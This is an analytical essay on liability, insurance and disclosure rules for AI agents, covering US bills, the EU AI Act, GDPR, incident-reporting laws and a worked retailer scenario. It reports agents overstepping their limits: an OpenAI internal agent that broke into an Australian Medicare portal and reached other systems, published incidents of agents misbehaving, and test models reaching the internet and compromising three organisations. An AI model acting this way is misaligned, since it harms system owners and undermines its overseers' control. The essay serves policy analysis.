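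The usual objection to full liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that prevents accidents for everyone on the road, although buyers pay only for their own benefit. Full liability could keep such a product off the market. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. This is reasonable where the wider benefit is large and measurable, as it might be for road safety, but a retailer that uses an agent to save money on refund staff has no obvious claim to a subsidy.

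Another problem with making the developer of a general-purpose model pay for all harm is that it would be paying for harm caused by tools it didn't choose and instructions it didn't write. It could raise its prices to cover this, but careful deployers would then subsidise careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart.

US lawmakers have proposed several ways of dividing liability, none of which appears to have become law by early December 2026.

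| Proposal | Who would be liable | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan | Developers | None: they pay even if they took reasonable care |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Operators and developers, for hacking | Knowledge and recklessness for operators, a lack of reasonable safeguards for developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Varies: the bill includes both negligence and strict liability |
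| A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis | Professionals who use AI, with a shield for developers | Developers lose the shield if they act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct |

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That would help people like the gym customer, who have no contract with anyone responsible, if the final text covers purely financial losses. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), a critic of the bill, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which Herbosch would use for bad training data. The bill's strict liability claim for unreasonably dangerous defects might cover bad training data instead.

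### People who chose the agent and people who didn't

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch separates people who choose to rely on an agent from those who are harmed by its mistakes without having chosen to use it. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can judge the risk and check the output. If the client is well informed, having him bear the loss encourages sensible use, and developers compete to offer better tools. A cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car could do neither. Having the cyclist bear the loss prevents no accidents, so Herbosch would give the cyclist a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

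The deployer's share would grow with its understanding of the agent's limits. Developers would therefore have a reason to explain those limits clearly, but also to issue long warnings that few people would read. Herbosch first calls strict liability necessary for both developers and deployers, but later rejects it for deployers because a flexible standard better suits their varied situations. Under that standard, the cyclist would have to show that the driver was careless, which is the burden the argument was meant to remove.

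Many people also fall between his two groups. A customer who asks a retailer's agent to update an address deals with it willingly, but perhaps only because the retailer no longer answers the phone. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Courts could take the same approach to agents and treat a person as having accepted a risk only if they had enough information to judge it and a practical alternative to using the agent.

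### Systems without intentions

Some laws apply only to people who act with a certain intention or knowledge, which leaves a gap when software acts. An employee who lies to a customer to avoid paying a refund may commit fraud. If an agent writes the same lie and nobody at the company wanted it to, perhaps no one had the required intention. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being liable under current law.

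In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School propose judging an agent's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and organisations behind it to those standards. The law could also presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions. Without such rules, a company could escape some duties by replacing employees with software.

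This argument is strong for civil claims, which result in compensation, but weaker for criminal law, which normally punishes people for their own guilty state of mind. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers criminally as well as civilly liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their agent could hack. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. "Should have known" is a familiar test for damages but a low one for imprisonment. To apply an objective standard, a court would also have to decide whether to compare the agent with a careful employee or with the best agent available.

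### Extra damages for near misses

Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster so large that the company responsible could never pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $200,000 of damage, and the evidence shows there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm. The expected harm from that risk was $10 million, so the court would add that amount to the $200,000. A developer that expected such awards would spend money on preventing these disasters. Weil returned to catastrophic risk in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

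The difficulty is estimating the 1 in 1,000 chance. Experts could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of 100, which would put the award anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 50 times. The proposal could also encourage developers to hide near misses, so it would need an enforceable duty to report them. Weil's diagnosis seems right, but a regulator could charge for catastrophic risk in advance more easily than a jury could estimate it afterwards.

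### Making the agent a legal person

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons". Supporters point out that companies are legal persons even though they have no minds. An agent with its own legal status and money would give victims one obvious defendant, so they wouldn't have to work out whether the developer or the deployer was at fault.

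If the law made an AI agent a legal person, the agent would have only the money that somebody gave it. If a retailer put $100,000 into its agent's account and the agent deleted a $4 million database, personhood would protect the retailer from the other $3.9 million. Herbosch adds that the law would have to define what the agent could do, set up an estate for it and appoint a human to represent it. Compulsory insurance would also give victims a source of payment, while keeping the agent's owner liable.

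### Should meeting a published failure rate protect the defendant?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated condition. For agents, the condition could be a published maximum failure rate, such as errors in no more than 0.1% of account changes. The retailer would know in advance what standard it had to meet, and its insurer could price the remaining risk. Companies would have a strong reason to test their agents, because an untested agent couldn't qualify.

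Existing safe harbours depend on procedures rather than results. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a defence to some data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. Lummis's bill would protect AI developers when trained professionals use their products. NBC News quotes her office as saying that outdated liability rules discourage innovation. It would be better to base protection on an agent's failure rate, since a company can follow a framework and still run an agent that fails too often.

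Full protection would be unfair to customers, though. At 500 changes a week and a 0.1% failure rate, 26 customers a year would lose $3,800 each, or $98,800 in total, with no claim against the retailer. The retailer would also have little reason to reduce errors. If a better model cost $20,000 a year and halved the errors, it would save customers $49,400 but the retailer only $2,600 in staff time, so the retailer wouldn't buy it. Herbosch similarly argues that developers of agents that outperform people still need a reason to improve them.

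An average failure rate also reveals little about a particular mistake. The retailer could meet the 0.1% limit while its account tool still accepted any account number, a flaw an engineer could fix in a day. If industry chose the rate, it might choose a lenient one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the owners of these tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

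A narrower safe harbour would avoid most of these problems. Meeting the rate could protect the retailer from punitive damages and create a presumption that it had been careful. A customer could rebut that presumption by pointing to a cheap precaution the retailer had missed. An independent auditor should confirm the rate, and the protection should lapse when the model changes.

A fund could still compensate customers. The US has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, and manufacturers have limited liability in return. If the retailer paid $3.80 into a fund for each of its 26,000 unsupervised account changes a year, the fund would receive $98,800, equal to the expected loss to customers. Paying for each change would also discourage the retailer from making changes worth less than the harm they cause.

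### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people can hold the nearest operator of an automated system responsible for something the operator had little power to control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here a human absorbs the blame and the system's reputation survives.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse, and early accounts stressed their errors. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand in those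 conditions, lost control within minutes.

An approval step can put a retail employee in the same position. Suppose a clerk approves 240 account changes in a shift, seeing only the agent's summary of each, and one turns out to be a theft. The log will show that the clerk approved it. The employer would normally have to compensate the customer, but the clerk could still be fired, and the managers who designed the approval screen might never have to explain its design.

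The concept doesn't excuse everyone who works beside a machine. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's failure to supervise its drivers properly and guard against complacency. The driver had enough control to deserve some blame, though it seems wrong that only she was prosecuted.

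### What Britain's vehicle law gets right

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the driver's seat to the company behind the vehicle. While the vehicle drives itself, that person remains responsible only for things they can control, such as insuring it.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to find out how the software failed. The insurer may refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or skipped an update that he should have known was critical to safety, but it still has to pay the cyclist.

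Deployers of other agents can copy the principle that whoever controls an action should be responsible for it. The retailer could state in writing that an employee is responsible for an approval only if the screen showed the evidence, the employee had enough time to read it, and the employee could refuse without penalty. The manager who allowed the agent to act would be responsible for every other action. The compensation scheme would be harder to copy because it relies on compulsory motor insurance, and insurance is not compulsory for agents in general.

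### Caps and indemnities

Contracts often move losses away from the party that would otherwise be legally liable. OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 capped its liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer had paid $60,000 in that period and a fault in the model caused a $4 million loss, the retailer could recover at most 1.5% of the loss. OpenAI also agreed to indemnify customers (cover their losses) for intellectual property claims, but not for an agent's mistaken actions. Customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built.

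A cap on the developer's liability can be fair between two well-informed companies. The retailer knows whether its agent can reach a $4 million database, while the developer may have thousands of customers whose exposure it can't see. The retailer could reasonably accept a low cap for ordinary errors and ask for a higher one where the developer is clearly better placed to prevent the harm, for example if the developer replaces the model without notice or conceals a known fault. The contract should also guarantee the retailer access to the developer's logs, which it will need to prove its case.

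Small deployers have little chance of negotiating such terms. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto companies with little ability to test or fix the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". These proposals are easiest to justify when a liability cap leaves nobody able to pay an injured outsider. If they voided every cap, developers might charge small companies much more or refuse to supply them.

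### What insurance covers

The retailer may already have several insurance policies, but none of them necessarily covers an agent's mistakes. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they never covered most wrong refunds and account changes. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion (CG 40 47) for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI is broad enough to include an agent built on a language model. The exclusion matters more to a company whose agent controls warehouse machinery than to the retailer.

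Some exclusions go further, such as one the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These policies are more relevant to financial losses. The exclusion applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could bar a claim because a supplier had used AI, even if the policyholder had not.

Many crime policies cover money lost to a fraudster's false instructions only if an employee relied on those instructions. If the fraudster deceives an AI agent, the insurer can argue that the loss isn't covered because no employee relied on them. The retailer should ask its insurers to confirm in writing that its policies cover actions the agent takes without approval.

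Insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 and has since advertised limits of up to $25 million. Armilla first assesses the system, and the policy can pay if it later performs worse than expected. One example given at launch was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Under such terms, the retailer would still have to pay for its 26 expected errors a year. A single disastrous deletion by an agent that was otherwise performing normally might not be covered either, so a buyer should check whether the policy covers one wrongful act or only a fall in average performance.

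Insuring small, predictable losses makes little sense, because the insurer will charge at least the expected loss plus its own costs. The retailer could set aside about $100,000 a year for wrong account changes and buy insurance for a sudden fault that affects thousands of accounts. Insurers worry most about this kind of fault. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

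### Defendants who can't pay

Liability only deters a company that has something to lose. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. It would save money by not buying a $50,000 safeguard that removed the danger. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, and moving from negligence to strict liability doesn't solve it.

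Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer would charge much less to a company that had bought the safeguard, but the required minimum has to be high enough. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, but Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to one pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco. The American nuclear industry has a much larger scheme, with $500 million of insurance for each site and a shared pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. This works for a small number of licensed reactors, and might work for the few companies that train the most powerful models.

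The law can also decide who bears the loss when a defendant goes bankrupt. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, but would have to stay if the developer had gone bankrupt, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's second model bill includes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any party at fault and leaves that party to recover the others' shares. Both rules protect victims by making companies bear the risk of their business partners' insolvency, so a deployer has good reason to check its developer's finances and insurance before signing a contract.

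Insurance doesn't help much when a private person runs an agent at home. Regulators could not easily check whether everyone who downloads a free agent is insured, and a household policy that covers accidental injury or property damage would probably not pay for a lost gym booking.

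## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

Customers can't claim for a wrongly changed account until they discover the change, and regulators can't act on a fault that nobody has reported. The law has separate disclosure rules for each kind of recipient. People who talk to an agent now have a clear right to know that it is one, but companies deciding whether to use an agent have much weaker rights to information about how often it fails.

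### People who deal with an agent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers the retailer's refund agent. The retailer would bear the duty if it had built the agent and ran it under its own name. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

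Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must get the notice by the start of their first interaction with the system. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks riskier contexts, such as complaints handling, will probably need periodic reminders. The system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. A line in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty, nor does calling the system an "assistant" or stating that "services on this website use AI".

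The Commission adds that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for. If a gym member's agent phones the reception desk, the receptionist should learn both that the caller is software and which member it represents. The article itself requires only the first disclosure, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court might not enforce the second. The second would still be useful, because the receptionist needs to know whom to contact if the agent cancels the wrong booking. At important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, an agent should also remind the person who instructed it that it is an AI.

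No notice is needed if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use would qualify, but a shop's helpdesk chatbot would not, because customers who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

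The duty also does not apply if an employee properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it as their own reply, but it still applies if an employee could have stepped in and did not. A clerk who forwards hundreds of drafts an hour is unlikely to count as reviewing them properly.

The disclosure rule doesn't cover exchanges between machines if their output isn't meant to reach a person. A provider often can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with software or a person. In that case, the Commission wants the agent built to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says that dealing with a machine removes only the need for notice, and that data protection law and the rules for high-risk uses may still apply.

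Article 50 covers conversations, so it does little for people whom an agent affects without talking to them. If the gym case had happened in the EU, Article 50 would not have required anyone to notify the customer who lost a place, because Andrew's agent dealt only with the booking software.

### People an agent makes decisions about

The GDPR requires a company to tell people if software alone makes decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The company must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. It must do both when it collects their data, and again if they ask.

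In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what "meaningful" requires. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Such an explanation could be hard to provide for an agent built on a language model, because the model's own account of its reasons may be false. The retailer could more reliably explain a refusal by showing which rule in the returns policy applied and what evidence the agent had.

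The AI Act will also require deployers of most high-risk systems to tell people that such a system is making or helping to make a decision about them. This duty will start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

Australia's rule is lighter. From 10 December 2026, according to the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, a privacy policy must mention automated decisions that use personal information and may significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The rule also covers decisions that a person makes with substantial help from software, so adding a human approval step does not avoid it. The legislation's examples include decisions affecting rights under a contract, which might cover refusing a refund if the amount were large enough to matter. But the company has to describe only the kinds of decisions and information involved. It doesn't have to tell a particular customer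 that software refused their claim, or explain why.

### Deployers who need to know how often an agent fails

A deployer can check whether an agent meets its failure threshold only if somebody has measured its failure rate. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider tested and the deployer can expect, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable misuse that could cause harm, the human oversight the system needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs.

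This would give an employer that buys a hiring agent most of what it needs, but it gives the retailer nothing, because its refund agent isn't high-risk. Since August 2025, a separate provision, Article 53, has required providers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. The act lists what this documentation must contain at a minimum, and failure rates aren't on the list.

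Developers publish little of this voluntarily. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public documents and information from developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Thirteen of the agents were highly autonomous, and developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those. The index describes the market at the end of 2025, and some developers have published more since. A developer may also have run tests and kept the results private, but a deployer can't set a threshold using results it hasn't seen.

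The retailer therefore has to get the information through its contract. A developer's statement that its agent is "99% accurate" is of little use. The retailer should ask for:

- the failure rate for each type of action, with the definition of a failure
- the number of trials, and the model, tools and instructions used in them
- the kinds of request on which the agent is known to fail
- notice before any change to the model, and prompt notice of serious faults that other customers find

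The retailer will still need its own trial, but the answers could let it reject an unsuitable agent before paying for one.

### Authorities, after a serious incident

Several laws require companies to report failures to a public authority. The laws differ in who must report, what triggers the duty and how quickly the report is due.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
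| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 for most systems |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
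| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A similar list | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| GDPR | Whoever controls the personal data | A data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Since 2018 |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation holding the data | A data breach likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | Since 2018 |

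Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it has already established a likely causal link to its system. It can send an incomplete report first. It can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities, so an employer using a hiring agent will have reporting duties too.

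The state laws don't apply to ordinary deployers. SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York's law uses a similar definition. Both also define reportable incidents narrowly. In California, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The remaining trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

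An agent could therefore delete a company's customer database without triggering either state law. For most deployers, the reporting rule that matters is the older one in data protection law. It depends on what happened to personal data and applies whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case of late disclosure involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved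 both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. At 2.42am Canberra time on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. It said a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information.

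Services Australia staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The same agent activity had also reached three other systems, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

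No reporting law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. The Privacy Act requires notification of breaches likely to cause serious harm to individuals, according to the OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, and this breach apparently exposed no personal information. Any duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data. Australia's reporting rules for critical infrastructure likewise apply to the system's operator, not the intruder. California's SB 53 would not have applied because nobody was hurt and the breach was far from catastrophic, and a report under that law would have gone to the state's emergency services office. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Australian criminal law forbids unauthorised access but doesn't require an intruder to report it. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about similar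 incidents, noted that prosecutors would also struggle to prove that anyone had intended the access.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate, but described its later cooperation as constructive. It also found that the government's own procedures were suited to malicious attacks and weren't designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind.

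On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour that isn't a cyber incident. Another is to explore a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber-security incidents. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and companies have no new duty until then. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not set a reporting rule or a start date.

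A deadline for reporting the breach would, by itself, have removed less than a third of the delay. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and another 29 to send the email, and the remaining nine passed inside the government. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have saved 26 days, and a 15-day deadline would have saved 14. To shorten the first and longest stage, developers would have to monitor their agents well enough to notice an intrusion while it is happening. To shorten the last, the government would need an address that somebody reads at all hours.

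### What developers have published voluntarily

OpenAI has since disclosed many more cases. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Sparke Helmore reports that in these, a model being tested in a partner's environment reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations, after a misunderstanding about whether it had internet access.

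These reports describe how agents get past their limits, which a deployer can use to plan its own tests. They don't give a failure rate. OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, and its review may have missed others, so nineteen incidents in billions of runs are not enough to conclude that misbehaviour is extremely rare, or that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than those of a developer that has published nothing.

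### Arguments against telling more people

The most common objection to wider disclosure is security. If OpenAI had published in August how its agent got into the Medicare portal, criminals could have used the same route before Services Australia fixed the flaw. This is a good reason to tell the system's owner privately first and publish after the repair, as security researchers usually do. But it does not justify OpenAI taking 29 days to tell Services Australia, which was exposed the whole time and was the only party able to fix the portal.

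Developers and deployers also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The objection has some force for detailed rules. If the retailer announced that its agent never asks for a photograph on claims under $25, it would soon receive many false claims just under that amount. The objection is weaker for failure rates, which may embarrass the company selling the agent but reveal almost nothing about how the agent works.

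The complaint that nobody reads notices has better evidence behind it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictional social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. The European Commission's guidelines also warn that too many notices cause "banner blindness".

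But people do respond to a short notice that reaches them at the right moment. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as skilled employees. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers may have become more used to AI since then, and some may have turned down an offer that would have suited them. Still, a drop that large gives companies a strong financial reason to leave the notice out. Together, the two studies favour the EU's approach of a notice at the start of the conversation over Australia's, which puts the information in a document that few customers will open.

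The most serious objection to disclosure is that it penalizes candid developers. A developer that searches billions of runs and publishes 19 incidents gets bad press, while one that never looks gets none. Australia's proposals could make this worse, because a company that reports an incident might be giving prosecutors evidence for a "failure to prevent" charge.

Aviation faced the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. They told their own airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. Pilots and others send confidential reports to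 NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded, and airlines must still report accidents to investigators.

Agents need a similar arrangement for near misses, such as a deletion that an automated check blocked. The Australian review recommends something close to this, and Bot Mutiny reports that the government will explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on its existing "limited use" rules. Under those rules, regulators generally can't use what a company tells the cyber-security agency about an incident as evidence against that company, though they can still gather the same facts in other ways.

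NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because many thousands of pilots could have sent it, but only a handful of companies could have sent a report about a frontier model breaking into a government website. Confidentiality would therefore protect a developer from penalties better than from being identified. The people harmed also need to know, because they may have to act. A customer whose account was wrongly changed has to check it for fraudulent orders, whereas a pilot's near miss usually leaves no victim with anything to do. The fairest rule is to require companies to tell the people affected and the authorities about actual harm, and to keep reports of near misses confidential, as they are for pilots.

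### Forty wrong accounts

Suppose the retailer changes its agent's instructions on a Friday. On Monday at 9 a.m. a customer reports that her account lists somebody else's email address. Employees search the log and find that the agent put wrong addresses on 40 accounts over the weekend. Thirty of the customers live in the EU, six in the United States and four in Australia. At $4,000 per account, the expected loss is $160,000. The retailer restores the approval step and corrects the addresses, then has to work out whom to tell.

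| Recipient | What the retailer owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 EU customers | A description of what happened, the likely consequences, what the retailer has done and whom to contact, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| The EU data protection authority | A report of the breach, unless a risk to customers is unlikely | By Thursday at 9 a.m. |
| The four Australian customers and the OAIC | An assessment, then notice if serious harm to any of them is likely | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable |
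| The six American customers | Depends on the state and on what information was exposed | Varies |
| AI regulators in the EU, California and New York | Nothing | – |

Under the GDPR, an unauthorised or accidental alteration of personal data is a breach, even if nobody stole anything. Whoever controls the new email address could reset the password and order goods, so the risk is probably high enough that the retailer must tell the customers as well as the authority. If the retailer doesn't know the cause by Thursday, it can report what it has and send the rest later. It also has to keep a record of the breach, whether or not it notifies anyone.

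American breach laws mostly cover the exposure of particular kinds of data, such as card numbers with their security codes or a login with its password. A wrong email address might not trigger them by itself. The retailer should still tell all 40 customers on Monday, because an early warning lets them stop a fraudulent order and a delay could count against the retailer in a negligence claim. It has to use the old email addresses or phone numbers, since a message to the new address would go to the wrong person and might alert a thief.

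The retailer doesn't have to disclose anything to the AI regulators, because its refund agent is not high-risk and it has not trained a frontier model. Telling customers at first contact that the agent was an AI doesn't reduce any of the retailer's other disclosure duties.

The retailer should also notify its insurer and the developer. Many policies let the insurer refuse a late claim, and the developer's contract may set its own deadline. No general law requires the retailer to warn the developer about a fault in an agent of this kind. But if the model misread an instruction that other shops also use, only the developer can warn them, and it may not know about the fault until the retailer reports it.
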